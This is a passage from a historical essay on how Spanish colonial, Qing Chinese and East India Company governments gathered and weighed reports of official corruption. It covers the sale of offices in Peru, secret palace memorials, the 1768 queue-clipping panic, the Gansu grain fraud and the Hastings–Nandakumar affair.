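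Guardado (2018), in *Corruption and the Value of Public Office*, applies this idea to changes in the membership of the audiencias. The Crown also sold seats on these courts, and posts under a court's supervision became more expensive when more of its judges had bought their seats. The effect came partly from judges with strong local connections, who had the most to gain from an informal agreement with the corregidores. Guardado (2023), in *Checks and Balances in the Colonial Government of Peru*, uses a similar method for 1687 to 1751 and also covers the court that audited the accounts.

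Another of her studies, *Office-Selling, Corruption, and Long-Term Development in Peru* (2018), compares prices in wartime and peacetime. European wars left the Crown short of money and less selective about who bought offices. Provinces where officials could extract more fetched higher prices and attracted worse governors. Today those provinces have lower household consumption, less schooling and fewer public services. The University of Exeter's summary of the research adds that the economic gap was already visible in 1827, soon after independence.

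These results are good evidence that buyers expected supervision to depend on who the supervisors were. They are weaker evidence of how much anyone stole, since a price reflects what a bidder hoped to gain. The wartime comparison also assumes that war did not change the honest value of some posts more than others, for instance by disrupting trade. Selling offices may not have been the whole problem either. The Journal of Politics' *Venality in a Hierarchical Bureaucracy*, which summarises Guardado's 2022 article, suggests that sales would have done much less harm if the buyers had resembled the men the Crown would otherwise have appointed.

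### More paper than the Council could read

Even an honest inquiry produced a very large file. Coronado's answers take up more than thirty printed pages in Aiton and Rey's translation, including their notes, and hundreds of other people answered the same questionnaire. All this was for the defence of just one of the officials whom Tello had accused, in a single visita. The Council also had to handle residencias from every province, lawsuits, requests for rewards and ordinary correspondence.

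Cortés's residencia began in 1529 and never concluded, and while he was in Spain the authorities used it as a reason not to let him go home. In 1544 he complained to Charles V in a letter that he was old, poor and in debt, and asked for impartial judges to settle his cases. The king's secretary wrote in the margin that there was no need to reply.

In 1567 and 1568 the Crown carried out a visita of the Council itself. Tello had recently spent three years as its president, and people who had worked for him testified against him. His secretary, Juan López de Velasco, said that he could and should have given more hearings to people with business before the Council.

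### Loyalty or knowledge

*The Empirical Empire* (Brendecke, 2016) suggests why the Crown kept inviting more complaints than it could handle. It argues that getting subjects to watch one another did more to secure their loyalty than to inform the king. In 1573 the king ordered his councillors to acquire "complete knowledge" of the empire and began an ambitious programme to collect it, but the government hardly used the results. The complaints deterred officials and also bound the people who made them to the Crown, since anyone who denounced a rival to the king accepted his right to judge between them. Even Cortés, who believed the Crown had taken everything from him, spent his last years petitioning it.

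Phelan, in *Autoridad y flexibilidad en la burocracia imperial española* (2018, translated from a 1960 article), offers a different explanation for the gap between Spanish law and what officials did. The Crown gave officials more orders than they could obey, and some conflicted, such as those to protect Indigenous people, keep the settlers content and send home more silver. Officials chose which orders to follow according to local conditions, and the king and Council kept the power to decide which failures to punish. Tello accused Mendoza of ignoring royal commands, but Tello himself had suspended the New Laws. If every official has broken some rule, an inquiry can always find a true charge, even against one who has served the king well.

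Phelan's account helps explain why the Council could absolve Mendoza without believing that he had obeyed every order. It is compatible with Brendecke's account, since a Crown that punishes selectively needs loyal officials more than it needs a complete list of their offences.

Petitions suggest that the Crown did learn from complaints. Royal decrees often begin by stating that the king has been informed of some abuse, and many repeat the wording of the petition that prompted them. After settlers and the religious orders sent representatives to Charles V to argue against the New Laws, he revoked the most controversial ones in October 1545. Peru was already in revolt, so he did not have to take the petitioners' word for the danger. But he had no comparable way to check whether Mendoza had taken gifts or withheld letters. The complaints therefore seem to have been a better guide to what the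 settlers would refuse to accept than to what any one official had done.

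## Qing China: secret reports, forced confessions and a silent province

The Qing emperors, who ruled China from 1644 to 1912, had their senior officials write to them in secret, whereas settlers in Spanish America usually complained to the king openly. The dynasty was Manchu, from the north-east, and its Chinese subjects vastly outnumbered the Manchus. Most provinces had a governor, and a governor-general usually supervised one or more provinces. In each province a treasurer handled taxes and grain, a judge reviewed criminal cases, and magistrates ran the counties.

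### The palace memorial

Palace memorials were reports that went straight to the emperor. Ordinary reports passed through several offices first, so clerks and ministers knew what was in them before he did. Elliott (2001) describes the procedure for palace memorials in *The Manchu-Language Archives of the Qing Dynasty*. The official had to write the memorial himself, and one of his servants carried it to Beijing in a locked box or sealed envelope and handed it in at an office near the gate to the inner palace. The emperor read it, wrote comments on it in red ink and sent it back. Each surviving memorial therefore contains both the official's report and the emperor's reply (Harvard University, *Palace Memorial XF 10.9.17*, 2021).

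Elliott describes more than a hundred memorials in Manchu from before 1693, the year from which historians used to date the system. In 1679 the Kangxi emperor (1661–1722) told a general in Mukden to find out secretly whether the region had gold, silver and other metals. Ten years later a minister in Beijing sent news of the capital while the emperor toured the south. Elliott concludes that the emperor first used the memorials to keep track of his own palace and capital. In 1693 he began receiving private reports from Li Xu and Cao Yin, two servants of the imperial household who worked in the south. Silas Wu, in *Communication and Imperial Control in China* (1970), thought the system had grown out of letters of greeting, to which the two men happened to add news. Ordinary Chinese officials could not send such memorials until about 1703.

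Kangxi's son, the Yongzheng emperor (1722–1735), extended the privilege to many more officials, including some who could now report on their own superiors. Two weeks after taking the throne, he ordered officials to return, at the end of each year, every memorial that carried an emperor's comments. According to The World of Chinese, officials sent about 2,500 secret reports in Kangxi's last 13 years and more than 25,000 in Yongzheng's 13. The true increase was probably smaller, because Kangxi had not required officials to return their memorials and many from his reign are lost. Elliott counts about 10,000 surviving memorials from Kangxi's whole reign and 33,000 from Yongzheng's, about 26,000 of them in Chinese.

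Beatrice Bartlett points out in *Monarchs and Ministers* that the system also appealed to the emperor because he could decide a matter privately without creating a precedent. This privacy did not last, because under the Qianlong emperor (1735–1796) the Grand Council, a small group of his closest advisers, read the memorials and proposed replies. The council's clerks logged each day's memorials along with the emperor's comments, according to Harvard University's *Ming-Qing Documents*. An official could still hide a report from nearby colleagues, but if he accused someone with a friend on the Grand Council, he had to assume that the friend would see it.

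### Keeping colleagues apart

Emperors had two reasons to stop officials in the same province from reading one another's reports. A treasurer was more likely to accuse his governor if the governor would never find out. And if the treasurer and the judge told the same story without seeing each other's reports, their agreement was evidence that the story was true.

A quarrel in 1711 shows how an emperor could use such reports. Zhang Boxing, the governor of Jiangsu, accused the governor-general, Gali, of taking a bribe over the provincial examinations, and Gali accused Zhang of various offences in return. Two teams of investigators recommended dismissing Zhang. But Kangxi was also receiving secret reports from Li Xu and Cao Yin, who worked for neither man, and in 1712 he overruled the investigators, dismissed Gali and kept Zhang. Li and Cao had local friends, so they were not perfectly neutral,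 but neither stood to get Gali's job. Jonathan Spence tells the story in *Ts'ao Yin and the K'ang-hsi Emperor* (1966).

The emperors also collected a lot of routine information. In 1709 Kangxi wrote a note on one official's memorial telling him to include current grain prices from then on. Officials came to report prices every month, harvests in tenths of a full crop, and rain by how deeply it had soaked into the soil. *清代旱涝灾害奏报刍议* (Wan, Sun and Zhang 2023), a Chinese article on drought and flood reports, describes deadlines for reporting a disaster and rules for verifying it. All this made lying harder. An official who invented a drought would also have to invent low rainfall, a poor harvest and high prices, and everyone else who reported on the province would have to make the same false reports.

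Yongzheng was good at this sort of inference. In 1726 a mediocre harvest and a small rise in prices made people in Fujian, on the south-east coast, nervous about running out of rice. This should not have happened if the public granaries were as full as officials said, so the emperor ordered an investigation. He warned the investigators that magistrates would borrow grain from rich families to fill the granaries for the inspection, and announced that he would confiscate any grain lent in this way. He also sent some thirty men who had just passed the highest civil service examination. Each took charge of the county he inspected, and took over the magistrate's post if he found a shortage. The graduates had no local ties to protect, but a man without a post had a strong reason to find a shortage. If anything kept them honest, it was the fact that somebody else could measure the grain again.

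Collecting figures did not expose errors unless someone compared them. In 1741, a clerk in Qimen, a county in Anhui, mistakenly recorded a small grain shortage as grain in stock. The annual reports repeated the mistake for about two decades, although the separate register that each new magistrate signed on taking office gave the correct figure. Officials noticed the contradiction only in 1758, when a change of magistrate happened to coincide with the annual report.

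### Soul-stealers

In 1768 people in the lower Yangtze region began to fear that sorcerers were stealing men's souls by clipping the ends of their queues, the long braids that Qing law required men to wear as a sign of submission to the dynasty. Philip Kuhn's *Soulstealers* (1990) reconstructs the affair from the palace memorials.

The rumours started in Deqing, in Zhejiang province, where masons were rebuilding a water gate. People believed that builders could strengthen the foundations by hammering in pieces of paper with living people's names on them, which would drain those people's souls. Kuhn traces some of the talk to monks who wanted to frighten pilgrims away from a more popular temple. In the spring, a crowd in nearby Xiaoshan seized some travelling monks after one of them asked a boy his name. A constable demanded money from the monks and, when they didn't pay, planted hair as evidence.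 They confessed under torture. When the case reached the provincial judge, he noticed contradictions in the testimony, the constable admitted what he had done, and the monks were freed.

So the governors' silence that spring was not necessarily a cover-up, because their courts had looked at cases of soul-stealing and found nothing in them. But silence was also convenient, since a governor who reported a panic would be admitting that his province was disorderly.

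By July the clippings had reached Shandong, several hundred kilometres to the north, and the Qianlong emperor had heard about them. He ordered the governors to find the sorcerers. Funihan, the governor of Shandong, soon reported that two beggars had confessed to clipping queues for master sorcerers who lived in the south. The governors of the provinces where the masters supposedly lived had reported nothing, so the emperor concluded that they were hiding something. He was partly right, because they had never told him about the cases in the spring. But after Funihan's false report, the emperor would not have believed a governor who truthfully wrote that he had searched and found no sorcerers, because a governor who had not bothered to look could have written the same thing.

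Kuhn argues that the emperor's real target was his own officials, according to China Books Review (2024). The emperor wanted to find out what they had known and why they had kept it from him. He probably did fear sedition too, since cutting off a queue could be an act of rebellion.

### Culprits on demand

The China Project's *The Emperor investigates soulstealing* (2020) describes the emperor's order to root out sorcerers by any means possible. Governors pressed magistrates, who pressed constables, who arrested people nobody would defend, mainly beggars and wandering monks. According to a History News Network article on Kuhn's work, officials eager to prove their loyalty then tortured them into confessing. In one case, the suspicious hair a monk was carrying was a keepsake from a married woman he was having an affair with.

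Torture made confessions almost worthless as evidence. If it would make 95 of every 100 guilty men confess and 90 of every 100 innocent ones, a guilty man is only about 1.06 times as likely to confess as an innocent one. If there were no sorcerers, every confession was false, and more arrests could only produce more false confessions.

The confessions also multiplied, because interrogators wanted the names of masters and accomplices and prisoners supplied them. The court circulated these names and descriptions to other provinces, where officials searched for people who matched them. This undid much of the benefit of secret memorials. Governors could not read one another's reports, but the emperor told each of them what the others' prisoners had said, so a Jiangsu confession that matched one from Shandong did little to confirm it.

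A governor under this pressure had three choices. He could report that he had found nothing and risk the emperor's anger. He could look busy by ordering patrols, questioning monks and sending long accounts of his efforts. Or he could produce a sorcerer, which kept him safe for the time being because the only people who could contradict him were in his own prison. Some prisoners died before they could do so. A provincial memorial of 1768 that Harvard University uses for teaching reports that an alleged traitor had died under interrogation.

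The cases collapsed after the court moved important prisoners out of the provinces and had grand councillors and judges question them again in Beijing and at the emperor's summer residence. The beggars from Shandong withdrew their confessions and said they had made them under torture. Funihan had assured the emperor that he had not used torture, but the councillors decided that he had. They discredited other stories by comparing prisoners' statements or bringing the prisoners face to face. The councillors could do this because they had no province to defend and had not made the arrests. But they still worked for an emperor who wanted the sorcerers found, so reporting that the evidence was no good took some courage.

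The emperor called off the hunt in early November without finding any master sorcerers. He demoted Funihan to provincial treasurer for lying about the torture. But he also disciplined officials in the south who had failed to report the spring cases, insisting that they had let the criminals get away. A sensible governor would have concluded that he should report the next rumour at once.

Tanii's Japanese study of the same affair, *乾隆時代の一広域犯罪事件と国家の対応*, treats the clippings as a real crime spread over a very wide area. In Tanii's view, the government stopped the investigation because so many people were travelling by then that it had no hope of catching culprits who struck and vanished into the crowd. Tanii calls the emperor's stated reason, sparing ordinary people further trouble, a pretext. Some people surely did lose part of their queues, and this argument helps explain why the government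 gave up. But it does not explain why the prisoners the authorities did catch turned out to have nothing to confess, and Kuhn's account fits that evidence better.

### Seven years of invented drought

Thirteen years later the emperor discovered that officials in Gansu, a poor and dry province in the north-west, had been lying to him since 1774. The fraud began with a scheme to fill the province's granaries. The government sold the title of imperial student, which carried some privileges and let the holder sit higher examinations. In Gansu, buyers were supposed to pay in grain, which officials would store against famine. The government had suspended such sales in 1766 because of abuses. Leerjin, the governor-general, got permission, with the support of Yu Minzhong, the most powerful member of the Grand Council, to restart them.

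Wang Danwang, the provincial treasurer, ran the scheme. He broke the rules from the start by taking silver instead of grain, and had the prefect and chief magistrate of Lanzhou, the provincial capital, collect it all. His accounts showed grain that did not exist. To remove it from the accounts, officials reported a drought and recorded the grain as handed out in relief, which let them share the silver. They did this year after year, and also obtained permission to build new granaries for the nonexistent grain.

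The figures looked odd almost immediately. In the first six months, 19,017 people had supposedly bought titles with more than 800,000 *shi* of grain (a *shi* was about 100 litres). The emperor asked how so many people in such a poor province could afford this, and where the grain came from. Leerjin replied that merchants travelling to and from Xinjiang, the newly conquered territory to the west, were buying local grain to pay for titles. The explanation was plausible, and the emperor accepted it, although Leerjin was himself one of the suspects. By the end of 1777 Leerjin claimed a total of 2,095,913 *shi*.

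Neighbouring Shaanxi had restarted its sales at the same time. According to an edict issued after the scandal, it had about 9,600 buyers between 1775 and 1780, less than a twentieth of Gansu's number. This implies at least 192,000 buyers in Gansu, which is so high that some historians suspect a mistake in the Shaanxi figure. But Chinese historians often give a figure of 274,450 buyers for Gansu, who paid 55 taels each (a tael was a little over an ounce of silver), or about 15 million taels in all. Shaanxi's 9,600 buyers would be 3.5% of Gansu's 274,450, so this count is at least compatible with the edict. Anyone who had compared the two provinces' returns in the 1770s would have had good reason to send an auditor.

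### Why nobody reported it

A conspiracy this large should have leaked if each official had decided independently whether to report it. Suppose that 100 officials knew about it and each had a 5% chance of reporting it in any given year. The chance that all of them would stay silent for even one year is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. These numbers are invented, but the silence suggests that something was keeping all the officials quiet at once.

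Most of the 100 could not write to the emperor directly, which partly explains the silence. Perhaps half a dozen men in the province could, and if only six had been able to report, the same assumptions give a 12% chance of silence for all seven years. In most provinces the governor and the governor-general could also report on each other, as Zhang Boxing and Gali had done, but in Gansu the governor-general did both jobs. Leerjin had sponsored the scheme, and the treasurer, normally another important informant, was running it. An official who bypassed them also had to consider that Yu Minzhong was in a position to see whatever reached the Grand Council.

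Nearly everyone had taken a share, from the governor-general down to the magistrates, so an official who exposed the fraud would have had to explain his own part in it. Even an honest newcomer was in difficulty if he hesitated, because the Qing punished officials for failing to denounce others, as the Assyrians had threatened to do. Inquiries into missing grain sometimes went back twenty or thirty years. A man who knew about the fraud in 1775 and said nothing was guilty of an offence by 1776, and he had more to lose by speaking the longer he waited.

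Wang Danwang left in 1777 to become governor of Zhejiang. His successor as treasurer, Wang Tingzan, quickly discovered the fraud. He could have blamed it all on Wang Danwang, but he kept quiet and let it continue. The government had counted on newcomers to report their predecessors. An incoming magistrate had to check his predecessor's grain and silver and became liable for any shortage he accepted, so he had a strong reason to complain. In 1800 the Jiaqing emperor, Qianlong's son, wrote that this had once worked well, but that outgoing and incoming magistrates now settled shortages privately, with written IOUs, while their superior looked on.

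In a case from Guangxi, in the far south, only the third magistrate to face a grain shortage reported it. The first lost 6,428 *shi* of grain when rain got into the granary, and left his successor too little silver to replace it. The second accepted the silver, asked in vain for more, and then lost another 2,747 *shi* in 1813. When he tried to hand over silver in the same way, the third refused it and reported them both. The third had not yet signed for anything, so he could accuse the others without accusing himself.

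The emperor sent special investigators to examine Gansu's granaries, and the officials deceived them too. Reports on rain, harvests and prices could have exposed an invented drought, but in Gansu they came through the same officials who had invented it. Drought was also believable there because in 1759 the north-west had suffered its worst crop failure between 1730 and 1900.

Li Chong, in *A New Probe Into the Causes of Official Corruption in the Qianlong Period*, blames the corruption on the emperor's attempt to control everything himself. Qianlong relied on personal interviews and palace memorials, but his power far exceeded his ability to check what people told him, so officials pretended to obey and did as they liked. The Gansu case partly supports this. A larger office in Beijing that compared the provinces' returns might have caught the fraud years earlier. But Yongzheng had governed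 in much the same way and had found the empty granaries in Fujian, so much depended on how the emperor used his reports.

### Rain in Gansu

In 1781 Muslims in Gansu rebelled and almost captured Lanzhou. The emperor sent two grand councillors, Heshen and Agui, to put down the revolt. Their reports mentioned rain, which Agui gave as a reason for delay. The emperor wondered why a province that had reported drought every year was suddenly so wet.

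This was better evidence than any of the province's own weather reports. Agui may have exaggerated the rain to excuse his slow progress, but he had no stake in whether Gansu's relief payments were honest, and he probably didn't know that the weather mattered to anyone except his soldiers. Nobody in Lanzhou could have asked him to leave out the rain without explaining why.

One wet season did not prove that the earlier droughts were invented, and some accounts of the scandal give more weight to the emperor noticing that both treasurers were surprisingly rich. Wang Tingzan had offered 40,000 taels towards the cost of the campaign, and Wang Danwang had earlier given 500,000 for sea walls in Zhejiang. The rain and the donations were each reason enough to look further. The emperor told Agui and a new governor-general, Li Shiyao, to audit the province's finances, and this time the investigators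 had an army with them and owed the local officials no favours. Leerjin was already under arrest for mishandling the rebellion, so his subordinates had less reason to protect him, and the fraud came out.

Searchers found about a million taels at Wang Danwang's home. The emperor had him beheaded, allowed Leerjin to kill himself and condemned Wang Tingzan to death by strangulation. Historians disagree about the other punishments. By one account, more than fifty officials were sentenced to death and about half of them later got lighter penalties, while according to one source 22 were beheaded immediately. Chinese historians often give a higher total of 56 executed and 46 banished. Some of the difference may come from counting only the first executions. Li Shiyao put the shortage to be repaid at 880,000 taels and 740,000 *shi* of grain. The much larger figure of 15 million taels is everything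 that buyers supposedly paid, while Li's is what the state was trying to recover from the culprits.

The clean-up led to another scandal when Chen Huizu, the governor-general who handled the confiscation of Wang Danwang's property in Zhejiang, turned out to have swapped some of the gold for silver.

### When secrecy helped and when it did not

Secrecy removed officials' fear of the people they might accuse, but not their other fears. It worked for Kangxi in 1712 because Li Xu and Cao Yin had taken no part in the quarrel between the two officials they reported on, and because he was not demanding a particular answer. In 1768 the governors were far more afraid of the emperor than of one another. He was the one reading their confidential letters, so they told him what he wanted to hear. In Gansu the officials were guilty themselves and feared what would happen to them if the truth came out,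 even if they reported it in secret.

An official in Gansu might have spoken up if the emperor had promised to pardon the first to confess. A similar promise in the sorcery cases of 1768 might have made things worse by giving prisoners another reason to invent accomplices. An earlier check by people outside the province would have helped on both occasions. A few weeks of questioning in Beijing were enough to discredit the sorcery confessions, and an honest count of the grain would have ended the Gansu fraud in its first year.

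Outside inspectors could also be too zealous. In 1767 an imperial commissioner named Mailaxun made surprise visits to counties in Hubei and Henan, measuring the grain in the bins from top to bottom. He pursued one magistrate so hard over a shortage of less than 1% that the emperor asked why. An inspector who treats small losses as crimes gives magistrates a reason to hide losses they might otherwise have reported.

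### Two sets of investigators in Zhejiang

In 1786 Qianlong sent a team under Cao Wenzhi, the minister of revenue, to investigate counties in Zhejiang that were not making up the shortages in their granaries and treasuries. He also told Dou Guangnai, the province's education commissioner, to look into the shortages. Miao (2004), in *乾隆朝黃梅案中民意的塑造及其影響*, a Chinese article on the affair, explains that an education commissioner had no authority to inspect local government but had a duty to report in secret. According to Miao, the emperor hoped that Dou and the team would keep a check on one another.

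Dou reported very large shortages in three counties, while Cao's team found much smaller ones. Dou also accused Huang Mei, the magistrate of Pingyang, of extorting money from the people on the pretext of covering the county's deficit. The emperor sent Agui to settle the matter. Agui found that one of Dou's other charges against Huang was false, and the emperor rebuked Dou. Each side claimed to know what the people of Pingyang thought, and Miao shows how differently the two sides described the same people's behaviour.

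Dou went to Pingyang himself to collect evidence. The new governor accused him of stirring up trouble and bullying witnesses, and the emperor stripped him of his post and ordered his arrest. But Dou had come back with receipts that Huang's office had given to the people who paid. These were much harder to dismiss than testimony, because Huang's own staff had issued them long before anyone investigated him. The emperor changed his mind, reopened the case against Huang and disciplined the senior investigators, including Agui, whose work had exposed the fraud in Gansu five years earlier.

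## Bengal under Warren Hastings: accusation and retaliation

Twelve years before Qianlong's investigators quarrelled in Zhejiang, Warren Hastings, the governor of Bengal, had to share his council with three men ordered to investigate abuses under his government. The East India Company had collected Bengal's taxes since 1765 and in practice ruled it. Its directors met in London, and a letter usually took about six months to reach Calcutta, so they often waited a year or more for an answer.

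Parliament's Regulating Act of 1773 named the five members of the council. Two of them, Warren Hastings, who became governor-general, and Richard Barwell, had made their careers in the Company. The other three, General Clavering, Colonel Monson and Philip Francis, arrived from England in October 1774. The council decided by majority, and Hastings had a casting vote only in a tie, so the three newcomers could overrule him whenever they agreed. The Act also provided for a Supreme Court of English judges in Calcutta.

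Burke criticises this design in two reports written for a House of Commons committee in 1783, collected in *The Works of the Right Honourable Edmund Burke, Vol. 08 (of 12)*. Parliament had put two likely suspects on the body meant to investigate them, and made one its head. If any of the newcomers died or fell ill, the suspects would control the inquiry. Burke later led the prosecution of Hastings, so these reports are partisan, but they reprint many original documents.

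### What the directors could check

The council kept unusually full minutes. According to Stephen's *The Story of Nuncomar and the Impeachment of Sir Elijah Impey* (1885), the minutes recorded every member's opinion on every question, and the members seem to have signed them at the time. The directors could see who had supported a decision and hold him to his reasons. When Hastings removed an official at the request of the nawab, Bengal's nominal ruler, the directors reminded him that he had earlier called the nawab a mere pageant, without even "the shadow of authority".

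Councillors who lost a vote could record a protest. The directors learned from these protests which decisions to examine and what the objections were, but not which side had the facts right. Government ministers also saw the Company's letters from India within fourteen days of their arrival.

Private letters were harder to check, because the other councillors had no chance to answer them. Barwell's letters, for example, include a short life of Nandakumar, the man who accused Hastings of bribery. The author of a letter could also disown it later. Hastings's agent in London offered the directors Hastings's resignation, and a committee of directors accepted it after inspecting the written instructions Hastings had given the agent. When the news reached Calcutta, Hastings denied having authorised the offer and stayed in office.

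The treasury accounts came closest to an independent check. In June 1780 Hastings told the council that he had deposited nearly 200,000 rupees, apparently his own, to pay for a military expedition. The Commons committee found no such payment in the books at or near that date. By then Hastings had told the directors that the money was not his. An auditor's list shows a deposit of 238,715 rupees in the same accounting year, and Hastings identified this as the sum in question. The accounts therefore showed that his first statement was misleading, but they could not show who had given him the money.

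### Nandakumar's charges

On 11 March 1775 Francis handed the council a letter from Nandakumar, a rich Brahmin of nearly seventy who had held some of the highest offices in Bengal. In 1772 Nandakumar had helped Hastings depose the nawab's deputy, Muhammad Reza Khan, and had hoped to succeed Khan, but Hastings abolished the post.

Nandakumar alleged that Hastings had taken bribes for appointments to the young nawab's household. Hastings had made Munny Begum, the widow of an earlier nawab, the boy's guardian, and Nandakumar's own son the household's steward. The letter listed the sums, the kinds of coin and the bags that held them, and named eight people who had handled the money. This detail counts in favour of the allegation, since any of the eight could have contradicted a false story.

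Nandakumar's motives were less reassuring. He told the council that he had written because Hastings refused to receive him while admitting two men of low reputation. Hastings said he had heard that Nandakumar had spent hours explaining the charges to Monson beforehand, and he put on record what he believed was an earlier draft of them so that London could compare the two versions. If Hastings was right, one of the men who proposed to judge the accusation had already discussed it with the accuser.

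Hastings refused to sit as a defendant before his own council and declared the meeting dissolved. The majority stayed, put Clavering in the chair and heard Nandakumar without Hastings. When other accusers came forward, Hastings again declared the meetings dissolved. The Company's lawyer thought Hastings had the legal power to dissolve the council, but added that no innocent governor had ever used it to stop an inquiry into himself.

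### The evidence of bribery

The best evidence against Hastings came from Munny Begum. In May 1775 an accountant produced papers suggesting that she had failed to account for 900,000 rupees. The majority sent Charles Goring to examine her books, and he sent back a paper under her seal. It listed a payment of 150,000 rupees (about £15,000) to Hastings for "an entertainment", and one of the same amount to Middleton, another Company official.

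She had a reason to blame others for the missing money, and Goring worked for Hastings's opponents. Hastings complained that she had given up the paper only because somebody had mistreated one of her servants. But when the council asked her Hastings's own questions, she confirmed the payment and called it customary, saying that visiting governors received 2,000 rupees a day. At that rate the sum would have covered 75 days. Burke found no statement in which Hastings denied receiving the money.

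Eight years later Hastings's agent gave the Commons committee a Persian paper accusing Goring of cruelty. It had no seal or signature, and its supposed translation was full of English idioms. Whoever wrote it meant to discredit Goring, yet accepted that Munny Begum had paid the money.

Hastings very probably took the 150,000 rupees, but it is much less certain that the money was the price of her appointment, as Nandakumar alleged. Her paper dates the payment to about 1772, before Parliament's ban on presents took effect, although the Company's contracts with its senior servants already forbade them.

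In another case, an accuser said that Khan Jahan Khan, who held a post at Hooghly worth 72,000 rupees a year, was paying 36,000 of it to Hastings and 4,000 to Hastings's Indian agent. The accuser offered to do the job for the remaining 32,000, which would save the Company 40,000. He stood to gain the post, much as Agrippa had gained Antipas's territory. Khan Jahan Khan refused to testify on oath, saying that it was beneath his rank, and the majority dismissed him for contempt. They sensibly gave the post to a third man, but they also treated the refusal as a sign that he was protecting Hastings, when a proud man with nothing to hide might have refused too.

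### The trial for forgery

Hastings accused Nandakumar of conspiring against him. While that case was pending, Mohun Persaud charged Nandakumar with forgery. The authorities arrested Nandakumar on 6 May, eight weeks after his letter to the council.

The forgery charge had nothing to do with Hastings. Nandakumar had collected 69,630 rupees from the estate of Bollakey Doss, a banker who died in 1769, by producing a bond in which Doss promised to pay for some lost jewels. One supposed witness to the bond, Commaul O Dien, testified that he had never witnessed it. He said he had once sent Nandakumar his seal to stamp a petition and had never got it back. Another supposed witness was dead, and a man who had known him for over twenty years swore that the signature was not his. Doss had also left a statement of his affairs that put his debt to Nandakumar at only 10,000 rupees. Nobkissen, a prominent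 Calcutta resident, first said that the signature was not in the dead man's usual hand, then refused to give his opinion because "the life of a Brahmin is at stake".

The trial lasted seven days in June, and on the last day the court sat until four in the morning. Defence witnesses contradicted the prosecution, whose lawyers, according to Stephen, were so weak that the judges had to cross-examine those witnesses themselves. A jury of British residents found Nandakumar guilty. Forgery carried the death penalty under an English statute but not under local law. The judges could have postponed the execution and referred the case to the king, but they did not, and Nandakumar was hanged on 5 August, before the council had finished inquiring into corruption.

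### Whether Hastings arranged the prosecution

Burke accused Hastings of using Elijah Impey, the chief justice and his old schoolfellow, to murder Nandakumar. A famous essay by the historian Macaulay made a similar accusation and left Impey infamous, though according to *A Vindication of Warren Hastings*, Macaulay regarded Hastings's part as self-defence. The *Vindication* denies that Hastings had any part in the prosecution and says there is no evidence that he did. Stephen, himself a judge, concluded that Macaulay had been wholly unjust to Impey. By then, according to The Spectator's *The Rehabilitation of Sir Elijah Impey*, people had long since stopped regarding Macaulay's historical judgments as sound. Henry Beveridge, an official in Bengal who had studied the case a few years before Stephen, sided with Burke.

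The history of the bond gives Hastings's defenders a good argument, because it shows that he did not invent the quarrel. The bond was already in dispute in a civil suit between 1772 and 1774, before Nandakumar accused anyone, and Commaul O Dien testified that Mohun Persaud had asked him about the seal in 1772. The new court also partly explains the timing, since its judges had arrived only the previous October.

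But even if the bond was forged, Hastings could have encouraged Mohun Persaud to prosecute. The court had been there for more than six months before the arrest, and the charge came just when Hastings most needed Nandakumar, his accuser, out of the way. Alternatively, Mohun Persaud may have seen for himself that Nandakumar now had a powerful enemy, and acted without any word from Hastings. The evidence does not settle whether Hastings was involved, and it is weaker against him than Burke's language suggests.

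### What other informants learned

Other potential informants could not tell whether Hastings had arranged the hanging either. They could see that Nandakumar had accused the governor-general in March and was dead in August, even though three of the five councillors supported the accuser. Burke thought one such case would deter more complaints than many fair judgments would encourage. He wrote, "The informant was hanged," and called Nandakumar's testimony the last evidence of its kind.

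The Commons committee was more careful about the silence that followed. It found no clear trace of presents for several years after 1775 and gave three possible reasons. The inquiries might have made officials stop taking presents or hide them better, and the misfortunes of the first informants had probably discouraged others. From 1780, at least, the silence did not mean that officials were honest. Hastings told the directors in 1782 that he had received presents worth about £200,000, mostly from people he did not name. He said he had used the money for the Company and could have concealed the presents forever. He may have been right that he could have concealed them, since there is no sign that any of the givers had reported him. Some of them may have kept quiet because they had received what they wanted in return.

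Hastings gained control of the council when Monson died in September 1776, because he and Barwell could now tie with Clavering and Francis, and he had the casting vote. He gave Khan Jahan Khan his post back. He also removed men whom the old majority had favoured, including Fowke, the Company's representative at Benares. The council told the directors that Fowke's job was finished, and the next day Hastings proposed another man for it. The directors ordered him to restore Fowke, but he refused, saying obedience would destroy his authority.

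In 1780 Bristow, whom Hastings had removed from a similar post in Oudh, wrote to the council to claim the job that the directors had twice ordered the council to give back to him. Hastings called the letter a public insult to his masters. But a Company rule forbade complaints in Europe against a councillor unless the council had seen them first, so Bristow had to bring his complaint about Hastings to Hastings himself. Economists have since studied this problem in formal models of informants.

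These removals are weaker evidence of retaliation than they may seem, because Hastings wanted the posts for his own allies, and Fowke and Bristow were his opponents' appointees, not known informants. But an official thinking of reporting Hastings would have noticed that the directors could not protect even a man they had ordered reinstated.

### What the quarrel told London

The split council did give the directors more information. Hastings and Barwell had tried to stop the inquiry into Hooghly, and without the other three councillors, nobody would have sent Goring to examine Munny Begum's accounts. The most useful facts were often those that neither side disputed. Hastings had every reason to deny receiving the 150,000 rupees if he could, and his opponents would have challenged any weak excuse.

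The councillors' opinions were worth much less. In May 1775 the majority declared that there was "no species of peculation" from which Hastings had abstained. They opposed him so regularly that they would probably have condemned a fairly honest governor too, and their condemnation therefore added little to the documents they sent with it. Hastings in turn attacked his accusers' motives instead of answering their charges. He promised the directors a full explanation in 1775 but still had not given one eight years later. Some reports remained useful despite the factional dispute, because a sealed account or a treasury entry had value as evidence no matter who sent it.

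Francis also warned in 1775 that councillors who agreed not to hear complaints against one another could hide each other's misconduct. Early in 1780 he and Hastings made a truce, and Hastings restored Fowke and Reza Khan, both of whom he had removed. He had refused to do this for the directors, but now he needed Francis's cooperation. The truce lasted only a few months before the two men fought a duel, and Francis left for England that December.

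The directors also failed to use what they knew. Of the four lawyers they asked about prosecuting Hastings, three were clearly in favour and the fourth doubted that it was prudent. In February 1777 the directors wrote to Calcutta that some of the cases were "flagrantly corrupt" and authorised the council to act. The charges they had in mind included those of Nandakumar, who had been dead for eighteen months. Hastings now controlled the council that would receive the letter, and nobody prosecuted him. Burke also blamed the shareholders, because men who had made fortunes in India could buy votes in the Company and use them to protect their friends.

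### The impeachment

The dispute had reached the British public by 1776, when an anonymous resident of Calcutta published *A narrative of facts leading to the trials of Maha Rajah Nundocomar*. Francis continued it in London, where he became a member of Parliament and an ally of Burke. In 1786 Burke presented charges against Hastings to the Commons, which then impeached him (prosecuted him before the House of Lords). Besides bribery, the charges covered his wars and his treatment of Indian rulers.

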